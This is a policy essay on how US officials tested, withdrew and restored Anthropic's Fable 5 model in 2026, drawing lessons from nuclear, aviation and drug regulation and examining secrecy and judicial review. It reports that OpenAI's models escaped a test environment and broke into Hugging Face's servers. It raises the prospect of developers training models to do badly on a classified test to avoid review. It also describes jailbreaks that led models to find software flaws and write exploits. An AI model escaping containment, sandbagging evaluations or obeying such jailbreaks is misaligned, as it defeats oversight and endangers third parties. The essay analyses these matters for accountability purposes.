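A dangerous flaw is more likely to get attention if the person reporting it is already in contact with the White House. Andy Jassy of Amazon was, and his remarks about Fable 5 came a day before the order. A small security firm with the same evidence might have waited weeks for a reply. Amazon sells AI models that compete with Anthropic's, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so sabotage is an unlikely motive. Just Security describes a broader suspicion that senior officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

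The treatment of GPT-5.6 adds to the suspicion. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, yet no withdrawal order followed the model's public release. Less than a month earlier, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 over what it describes as one narrow jailbreak. The difference may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI had first held GPT-5.6 back at the government's request and had worked to block each reported jailbreak, and officials may have judged the model less dangerous than Fable 5. They may also have learned from the June withdrawal how much trouble one causes. But without a standard that applied to both models, officials would find it hard to prove that they treated the companies alike.

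Favouritism can affect customers too. When Lutnick allowed more than 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, a security company on the list gained a tool that its competitors could not buy. Restrictions that apply equally to everyone can also favour the largest developers, which, as Mehta observes, may be the only ones that can afford to comply.

### Nuclear power: separating the promoter from the regulator

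The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was created to separate the regulation of nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power. According to the NRC's *History*, a 1954 law had given both jobs to the Atomic Energy Commission. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs, according to a historical account by the NRC. On 11 October that year President Ford signed the law that divided the commission. The NRC took over regulation the following January, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development, according to an official history (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

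The NRC (2014) credited the split, which Congress made in 1975, with making oversight of the industry credible. But after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. One of the agency's own commissioners told the inquiry that the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry."

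The Kemeny Commission also criticised the NRC for labelling safety problems that affected several plants "generic", which allowed it to finish licensing a plant without solving them. Officials could easily treat jailbreaks the same way. Anthropic argued in June that many other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. That was a fair reason not to single out Fable 5, but a weakness that every model shares can still cause harm.

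The 1974 split took the promotion of nuclear power away from the regulator but left the regulator's other powers together. The NRC still sets the conditions for running a reactor and can order it to close. Two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, it shut down five plants because of an error in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The split is therefore a good precedent for taking AI testing away from a department that promotes AI exports, but it does little to support putting testers and enforcers in different agencies.

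Separation can also make a regulator too cautious, since an agency with no stake in an industry's success gets blame for accidents but no credit for cheap electricity. Congress evidently thought this had happened to the NRC, because in 2024 it directed the agency to revise its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. An AI regulator would face the same pressure with less time to decide, because developers replace their best models within months, while a reactor design stays much the same for decades.

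### Aircraft: companies that certify their own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft and can ground them. It has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software reacted to false sensor readings and two 737 MAXs crashed, killing 346 people.

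The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, reported in 2019 that the agency had known too little about the software to assess it independently. In 2020, after an investigation, the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions and concealment at Boeing and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf reported perceiving undue pressure. The committee described other cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing.

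The FAA's conduct between the crashes looks like the delay in the earlier example. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's life if nobody fixed the problem. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a software change. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The FAA may have been reluctant to admit an error, but its officials said they were waiting for data linking the two accidents, and the agency had expected its warning to pilots to keep the risk acceptable until the repair was ready.

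At Boeing, company employees did the government's work and officials knew too little about the product, whereas in co-design officials take part in the company's work and should learn more about it. Co-design still carries the danger that officials will depend on the company's staff, and Anthropic's promise to provide engineers for government testers could increase that dependence. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software, which separating the agency's functions would not have prevented.

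Congress responded in 2020 by tightening the FAA's control over the employees who act for it, but it let delegation continue and left the same agency in charge of certifying and grounding aircraft. The comparison with AI is weakest in how failures arise, because attackers deliberately search for gaps in an AI model's safeguards, whereas nobody was trying to make the 737 MAX crash. A regulator can therefore infer less from an AI model's safe record in testing than from an aircraft's.

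### Drugs: negotiating a label and withdrawing the product

Drug regulation is the closest of these precedents. The FDA approves a drug, works out the wording of its label with the manufacturer and can later withdraw its approval. The label sets limits on how doctors should use the drug, much as a refusal policy sets limits on what a model should do.

The painkiller Vioxx is an example of how this arrangement can go wrong. The FDA approved it in 1999. A large trial the following year found several times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking an older drug. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that the older drug was protecting the heart. The FDA and Merck did not agree on a new label describing the finding until April 2002. In September 2004 another trial showed that Vioxx itself raised the risk, and Merck withdrew the drug without an order from the FDA.

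In November 2004, David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told the Senate that the agency had an inherent conflict of interest, because the office that had approved a drug also decided what to do when problems appeared. Acting meant questioning its own work. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA lacked a clear and effective process for decisions about drugs already on the market. The FDA's safety specialists could advise the approving office but had no independent power to decide. The same year, the Institute of Medicine recommended that the approving office and the safety office share authority over safety decisions after approval.

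These findings support the idea that an agency will be slow to withdraw what it has approved, but the Vioxx case involved another problem that bears directly on AI. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the FDA could withdraw a drug but could not simply order a manufacturer to change its label. An FDA official told the Senate in 2005 that the agency had to negotiate the wording. The Commerce Department was in a similar position in June 2026. It could keep Fable 5 from foreigners but had no express power to specify a classifier. An agency that can only ask for changes or remove the product may wait too long or do something too drastic.

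Regulating AI models differs from regulating drugs in the evidence available and in what a restriction does. Before approving a drug, the FDA usually has results from trials on hundreds or thousands of patients, and doctors report harm afterwards. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model. Doctors can also prescribe a drug for uses its label doesn't list, but a classifier blocks the user, so an unnecessary restriction on a model does more harm than an unnecessary sentence on a label.

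### The case for keeping the roles together

The NRC, the FAA and the FDA all set conditions for a product and can take it out of use. After each of the failures described above, inquiries or legislators changed how the agency worked, but Congress left both powers in the same agency for good reasons.

One advantage of giving both powers to the same body is speed. If a tester discovers that criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, an agency that can act on the finding itself will save hours or days. The June order came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. But speed is only useful if the decision is sound, and Anthropic and the government still disagree about whether the June order was.

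A stronger reason is that few people can judge how dangerous a jailbreak is, and many of them earn far more at AI companies than they would in government. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. A separate enforcement agency would have to compete for the same people, borrow them or decide without them. Mehta warns at length about abuse by regulators, but still suggests that BIS could receive reports about dangerous systems and CAISI could evaluate them, because BIS has legal powers and CAISI has technical knowledge.

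Supporters of combined roles also argue that companies take advice more seriously when the adviser can enforce it. The Brennan Center wants the government to work with developers on safeguards but keep enough leverage to slow or stop a release. Even Anthropic, on the night it took Fable 5 offline, repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

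The record on this point is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI fixed many flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had found, although neither body could order anything and the export controls on Fable 5 were still months away. Developers evidently accept good technical advice without a threat, at least when the repair is inexpensive and the flaw could embarrass them. They might be less willing to delay a profitable model for three months. The NNSA also cooperated on the nuclear-weapons classifier without a general power to withdraw chatbots, though it does have legal powers over nuclear technology. The power to order a withdrawal is probably most useful for the few expensive changes that a developer would otherwise refuse, and least useful for the routine exchange of findings, where it may make engineers less candid.

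### Partial separation within one agency

An agency can keep both roles and give them to different people. In some formal hearings, the US Administrative Procedure Act already bars an official who investigated or prosecuted a case from helping to decide it. *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) concerned a medical board that investigated a doctor and could also suspend his licence. The Supreme Court held that combining these roles does not by itself make a decision unfair, and that a person who objects must show actual bias or an unacceptable risk of it.

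For AI, one team could advise a developer on its classifier, and a separate team could decide whether to recommend a withdrawal. This should reduce delay, because the second team would have no mistake of its own to admit. If its share of the agency's embarrassment were 10 instead of 40, it would act when the expected harm reached 110 instead of 140. The second team could still ask the first for facts.

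Separate teams would do less to reduce the pressure on developers. A company cares about whether a refusal could reach someone with the power to withdraw its model, and it can't see what officials tell each other. A rule that kept the advisers from passing on a company's refusals might help, but it would need an exception for serious dangers, and the company would not know how officials interpreted that exception. Separate teams also do little to prevent capture if both use the same company's computers.

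CAISI and BIS were already partly separate in June, with different staff, skills and legal duties. The testers still lacked an independent voice, since nobody had to follow their findings or explain a decision to disregard them. The separation also did not protect Anthropic from a hasty decision. Kessler told Congress that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none needed to.

The limits on combining these roles are weakest for the most senior officials. The Administrative Procedure Act's separation-of-functions rule exempts the head of an agency, and export control law exempts BIS's licensing decisions from the rule. Lutnick could therefore supervise the people who tested Fable 5's safeguards, hear their views on the new classifier and decide when the model could return. Moving the testers to the White House would take them out of his control, but the president would still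 control both the testers and the department that can issue the order.

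## What does the public get to see?

The testers and the enforcers both work under the president, so accountability depends heavily on how much of their work outsiders can check. In the Fable 5 case, outsiders could check very little. The White House published Executive Order 14409 in full, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have published any of its three letters to Anthropic. Most of what the public knows about the new safety classifier comes from the company that trained it.

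| Subject | Who told the public | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The order of 12 June | Anthropic that night, David Sacks the next day, and Bloomberg, which published the letter on 16 June | The risk evaluation behind the order |
| The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June | Reporters who learned of a second letter | The approved organisations and how officials chose them |
| The end of the controls on 30 June | Anthropic, and Reuters on the third letter | The full terms |
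| The new Fable 5 classifier | Anthropic, on 30 June | The rule it applies, its false-positive rate and any part officials had in its design |
| CAISI's tests of the safeguards | Anthropic, on 30 June | CAISI's own findings |
| The classified test for covered frontier models | The White House, which described its purpose on 2 June | The questions, the threshold and the results |
| The voluntary framework | People briefed on it, mainly through Axios, from 4 August | The text, the full list of participants and the legal basis |

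Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the original flaw look small and the repair look strong, and officials have not published test results for either.

The public knows even less about the classified test. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share responsibility for setting it up, according to the Brennan Center. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that outsiders cannot judge the quality of benchmarks they never see.

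### Did officials stop CAISI from publishing?

On 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. They said Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

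Nobody appears to have published the instruction, and CAISI's later output does not settle whether officials gave it. On 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Z.ai had released the model only on 16 June, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), so the gap could simply be the time the work took. The Journal's sources and the lack of a denial from the White House are better evidence, and they make a short pause likely but do not prove it.

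If there was a pause, it has ended for Chinese models. In July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and NIST's list of CAISI's publications also includes an item on the later GLM-5.3. The list has no assessment of an American model since June, but the reported instruction may have little to do with that, because CAISI rarely published assessments of American models even before the instruction. CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. Since the Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025, however, its published assessments of individual models appear to have been mostly or entirely of Chinese ones, although it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

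The public can read the US government's own assessment of a Chinese model's safeguards, but depends on companies to share its assessments of American ones. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let the model help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. CAISI evidently has results for American safeguards that it considers safe to publish, at least for comparison with a foreign model.

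Members of both parties in Congress have asked for more to be made public. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Khanna, a Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the reported block on CAISI's assessments. Khanna also cited reports that CAISI's work on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration's own AI plan had directed it to study.

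Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the department took down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, but none appears to be public.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On 4 August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the voluntary framework would get its details. Three days later, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act gives anyone a right to federal agencies' records unless an exemption applies. The group's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked for any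 passages that the agencies could separate from protected material, and for a list of whatever they withheld.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asks how the review works, who takes part and how officials choose the trusted partners, but does not ask for the classified test or its thresholds. It argues that Congress and the courts cannot oversee a programme or review decisions that they have never seen. It also argues that ordinary delays would make the information useless, because developers release new models every few weeks or months.

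In mid-September the White House science office handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) learned little from them except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused on 30 October to release any of the records it had found, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy.

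The refusal came with an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July 2026
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May
- 28 records, nearly all emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release, dated from 25 June to 17 September

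The earliest emails on this short list date from the day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Some of the records may concern Mythos 5, which more than 100 organisations got back the same week. Still, the records are more consistent with reports that officials cleared OpenAI's first customers than with a White House official's statement in July that companies alone decide how widely to release their models. The emails continued into September, so officials were still approving early users after they had finished the framework.

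The government offered the May draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The draft was written nine days before President Trump signed the final order, so it may not describe the authority that officials rely on now. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July, but the index lists no record of them.

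The case for secrecy is strongest for the names of the trusted partners. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists, which a company's rivals would like to see. Attackers might also target organisations that have early access to a powerful model. But some names are already public, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the first Mythos model. None of these concerns applies to the criteria officials used.

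Withholding the whole framework is harder to justify. One exemption the government cites covers only classified information. Yet on 3 August a White House official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified, adding that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Officials then showed it to company staff at the White House. They may have classified some of it later, as the rules sometimes allow, but they would still have to explain why they cannot release a single paragraph.

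The government also relies on a 2015 law that protects cyber threat information shared by companies, and on an exemption for internal advice and presidential communications. The 2015 law seems a poor fit for a document that officials wrote. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that the exemption for internal advice does not cover an agency's "working law", the rules it applies. The administration could answer that a voluntary framework is not law. A judge who agreed with critics that the review amounts to licensing would have more reason to order the framework's release. Even then, the privilege for presidential communications might still apply, since it can cover final documents.

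By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds.

### Who else wants the text

On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included the left-leaning Center for American Progress as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation. The signatories accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, which they argued Congress needs to write its own AI law. The administration does not appear to have answered. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it on 13 October, and the refusal in the lawsuit came on 30 October.

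Smaller developers have a more practical complaint, which is that they know too little about the review. People familiar with the August meeting told Semafor that firms that weren't there might not volunteer for this reason. A start-up with a strong new model would want to know what it had to hand over, how long its own engineers might lose access and whether officials would keep its secrets. OpenAI and Google can put such questions to officials. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, also reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

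Secrecy and exclusion hurt more than just outsiders and small firms. Nolan notes that companies trying to catch up with the leaders may benefit from facing fewer obstacles. But they can't weigh that benefit against the loss of government approval without knowing what approval involves. There is no sign that the administration has since given them the text.

### What officials could safely publish

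Officials have good reasons to keep some things secret. An attacker who learned which techniques still get past a filter could use them immediately. A developer that knew the questions in the classified test could train its model to do badly on them and so avoid a review. Companies might stop giving officials access to unreleased models if details about those models reached competitors. A full explanation of a threat could also reveal what intelligence agencies know about a foreign hacking group.

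Very little of this applies to the rules of the review. Knowing who can request a review, how long it lasts and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner would not help anyone attack a hospital. The threshold for a covered model is an exception, because a developer could design a model to fall just below it. If the seven pages include that number, officials could redact it and publish the rest.

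Governments can usually publish a decision and its main reasons safely. On the night of the June order, Anthropic told the public that someone had used a narrow jailbreak to find software flaws, but it did not explain the technique. Commerce could have given its reasons in the same detail. If a reason is classified, officials can at least say that they are relying on classified evidence and name the law they are using.

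Publishing overall test results is somewhat riskier. A report that testers broke a safeguard in six hours confirms that it can be broken, and a low score might draw attackers to the weakest model. But attackers already assume that safeguards can fail, and OpenAI publishes such results from UK AISI in its system cards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages. Waiting to publish until the developer has repaired a flaw removes most of the remaining danger. NIST also assigns CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations", so CAISI's staff already have to separate classified material from unclassified.

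The prompts that get past a filter, and the exact gaps in it, should stay secret for as long as they work.

Protect Democracy points to a recent case in which a company published a great deal. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, within roughly six weeks of the incident, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report explaining why its safeguards had failed. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work.

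This is good evidence that a detailed account of a serious failure can come out quickly, but weaker evidence about safety classifiers. OpenAI could close off the test environment before it published, whereas millions of people can probe a classifier on a public model every day. A report on Fable 5's filter would need more cuts, but some of it could still be published.

### What state laws require

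No US law appears to require a company to disclose that a government shaped one of its restrictions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to explain any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they generally must describe the kind of material removed and why.

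The duty to mention outside evaluators could well cover CAISI's tests. It doesn't clearly cover a suggestion from CAISI about what a filter should block, because that is help with a safeguard, not an assessment of a risk. A developer might also argue that adding a new classifier around an unchanged model is not a substantial modification. Anthropic chose to mention the government in July, though it could probably have complied with SB 53 without doing so.

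New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee the developers. It too contains no rule about government influence on safeguards.

### A public notice for Fable 5

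A short notice could fill this gap. Suppose that Anthropic and the Commerce Department had to publish one page whenever a developer changed a restriction on a released model at the government's request. The notice for 1 July 2026 might have looked like this:

| Entry | What the notice could state | Can the public record fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The Commerce Department imposed and lifted the controls, and CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Partly. Nobody has disclosed whether officials helped design the classifier |
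| Behaviour blocked | The technique in Amazon's report, which led the model to find software flaws and write one exploit | Partly. Anthropic has not published the rule |
| Harmful requests missed | Before: unknown. After: under 1% of attempts with that technique | Partly. The figure is Anthropic's own |
| Harmless requests blocked | Before: unknown. After: more than before, in routine coding and debugging | No. There are no figures |
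| Legal basis | For the order, two export control provisions. For the classifier, none | Partly. Nobody has said whether the classifier was a condition for lifting the order |
| Dissent | Anthropic considered the flaw too minor to justify a recall | Partly. The views of CAISI's staff and other agencies are unknown |
| Review date | None | No |

No entry can be completed from the public record, but most of the missing information could be published safely. For example, Anthropic could have published the change in false positives from the tighter filter in July. It published a comparable figure when it loosened the cyber safeguards for Fable 5.1, and the July figure would have been no more useful to an attacker.

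CAISI could have checked that figure by running both versions of the filter on the same harmless requests. If the old version blocked 20 out of 1,000 ordinary coding requests and the new one blocked 45 (invented numbers), customers would know how many more harmless requests the new version blocks, and could ask whether blocking Amazon's technique was worth it. A separate figure for security workers would be even more useful.

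The entry on dissent would be the hardest to fill in honestly. Officials may hold back their doubts if they expect the press to report them, and a company that fears new controls may decide not to object. An empty entry would not prove that everyone agreed. Testers might disclose more if their disagreements were published in an unsigned summary, though the company would still have to put its name to its own objections.

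Adding a review date would take almost no effort and might change the most. With a 90-day limit, the July classifier would have come up for review on 29 September. Anthropic and the department would then have had to state whether Fable 5 still needed to block so much routine work, and the public would have known whether officials agreed to the looser filter in Fable 5.1.

If the company wrote the whole notice, the public would again have to rely on one side's account. It would be better for each party to be accountable for the part it knows about: CAISI for the error rates, Commerce for the legal basis, and Anthropic for the blocked behaviour and its own objections.

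Deciding when a notice is due would also be difficult. Government testers may make dozens of suggestions about one set of safeguards, and a notice for each would make the important ones hard to find. Requiring notices only for changes in what a released model blocks, or in who may use it, would keep the number down. But this rule would miss restrictions that officials request before launch, when they have most of their contact with developers. A notice published on the day of release could cover those, as long as someone had recorded what officials asked for.

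## Who can review or overturn these decisions?

A public notice would show what officials had changed in a model, but it would not give anyone a way to reverse the change. No court or outside body ruled on the June order while it was in force. One customer sued but later dropped the case, and Congress questioned the head of BIS only after the controls had ended. Judges, government auditors and Congress all have some power over such orders, but judges have much less than usual under export control law.

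### Challenging an export order in court

People harmed by a federal agency's decision usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set the decision aside if it was arbitrary or lacked evidence. Section 4821 in title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export controls from nearly all of the Act, including the duty to consult the public on new rules, the rules on formal hearings and the whole chapter on judicial review. The exceptions concern penalties, so Commerce has to offer a company a hearing before fining it for breaking an order, but not before issuing the order.

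A court therefore cannot ask, as it ordinarily would, whether Commerce had good reason to think Fable 5 was dangerous, which was the main point in dispute. This kind of gap was already a concern in 1991, when an earlier export law was in force. That year the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, issued a recommendation called *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*.

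Courts can hear constitutional claims despite the exemption. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring such claims even though the law left dismissals to the agency director's discretion. A developer could argue that an order punished it for its speech, as Anthropic argued in the Pentagon case, or that Commerce denied it due process by acting without a hearing.

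A plaintiff can also argue that the agency had no legal power to act, but this argument is very hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Commerce's blacklisting of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had linked to forced labour. The company argued that the 2018 export control act did not allow blacklisting over human rights. The court held that, without ordinary review, the company had to show that Commerce had broken a clear and specific prohibition. Many lawyers doubt that using a chatbot remotely is an export, but under that test a judge who shared their doubts might still have upheld the June order, because no statute plainly says that remote use is not an export.

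### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June 2026 in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order barred some of Legion's developers, Canadians working from Canada, from using Fable 5. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion told the court it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously" and could never make up the lost time.

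Few customers would have had a better case than Legion, which could show who had harmed it and how. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. A published government letter had barred Legion's staff from using the model.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion argued, among other claims, that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials". This was a sensible argument because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act expressly forbids controls on such materials, and a plaintiff needs an express ban after the Esquel ruling. But Commerce had relied on a different statute, so the government could have replied that the ban did not apply.

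Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company had dropped the case by the end of July, so no court had to rule on them. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

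Lifting an order does not always end a lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its no-fly list and argued that his case was over. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off the list. Legion could have similarly argued that its case was not over, since Lutnick had kept the right to restore the controls. But it would have been paying lawyers to fight an order that no longer affected it.

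### Why developers and users rarely sue

Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. When reporters asked why, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. The company had sued the Pentagon twice that year, so it was evidently willing to go to court, but a developer with a model offline has more to gain from negotiating. Anthropic got its models back 18 days after the order, whereas the district court ruled against the Pentagon's designation of the company in August, almost six months after it was made. A judge can suspend an order much sooner, but Anthropic would have had to show that it was likely to win. It would also have been suing the department whose goodwill it needed.

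Anthropic's public position might have hurt its case. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* points out that courts give officials more leeway on national security, and that Amodei had argued in an essay earlier in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models. But Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, so Anthropic could have cited the same essay in its favour.

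Once a developer reaches a settlement, it has little reason to challenge the terms, even though they also affect its users. A programmer whose harmless requests are blocked by the new Fable 5 classifier has no government order to challenge, and would face the same problem of proof as the users in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Users abroad have an even weaker position, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating overseas have no First Amendment rights. For most users, the loss is also too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

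### Auditors, investigators and CAISI

Each large federal department has an inspector general, who can demand its records and report to Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out whether officials had a written risk evaluation of Fable 5 on 12 June, which Kessler's testimony left unclear. However, an inspector general cannot cancel an order and can be removed by the president. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

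The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the president cannot redirect its staff. It too can only investigate and recommend, but its findings sometimes lead to new laws. It criticized the FDA in 2006, and a year later Congress let the FDA order changes to drug labels.

Both bodies would act only after the fact. CAISI's testers could provide a much earlier check, because an official who wanted to withdraw a model would have trouble ignoring a published CAISI report that the model's safeguards were strong. That works only if CAISI can reach and publish unwelcome findings, but by November 2026 its officials were reportedly answering informally to the White House. The centre also had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to ABC News. Some critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others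 think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

No altered finding is publicly known, but that is not very reassuring when CAISI publishes so little about American models. Congress could require CAISI to publish its main findings within a fixed time. This would probably protect the centre better than a rule against dismissing its director, because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield agency heads from removal since 2020.

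The June order also removed a possible second opinion on the jailbreak. UK AISI was evaluating Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the order cut off its access, according to The Next Web. Politico reported that Bessent and Cairncross told Amodei the National Security Agency had verified the jailbreak. With continued access, UK AISI might have been able to judge whether the jailbreak was as powerful as the administration believed.

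### Amodei's case for a limited blocking power

On 10 June, two days before it lost Fable 5, Anthropic published a framework asking Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay those that posed catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending.

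In an essay that month, Amodei argued that officials should have this power to stop a model that presented "unacceptable risks", but only after a third-party assessment and only for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism. The case for such a law is stronger after June, when officials used a power with no agreed threshold for danger and the company could not find out exactly what it had to fix.

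Forecast International notes that the June order met some of Amodei's conditions, at least loosely. It concerned cyberattacks and followed a finding by researchers at another company, Amazon. But those researchers had found a flaw but had not assessed whether the model should stay on sale, and Amodei's condition makes little sense if any outside bug report satisfies it.

Some critics distrust the proposal because of who made it. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court. Others worry about who would use the power. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it warns that a president could secretly give one party's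 national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party's. It wants any restriction to come with public disclosure and access to the courts, whichever law officials use.

It also suggests letting Congress override such orders. This check would be weaker than it sounds, because Congress would have to pass a law, which the president who approved the order could veto. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone.

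### Three proposals for stopping a model

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to LegiScan, three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and it went to committee on 23 July. The same day, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow them or shut them down.

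Anthropic then circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model.

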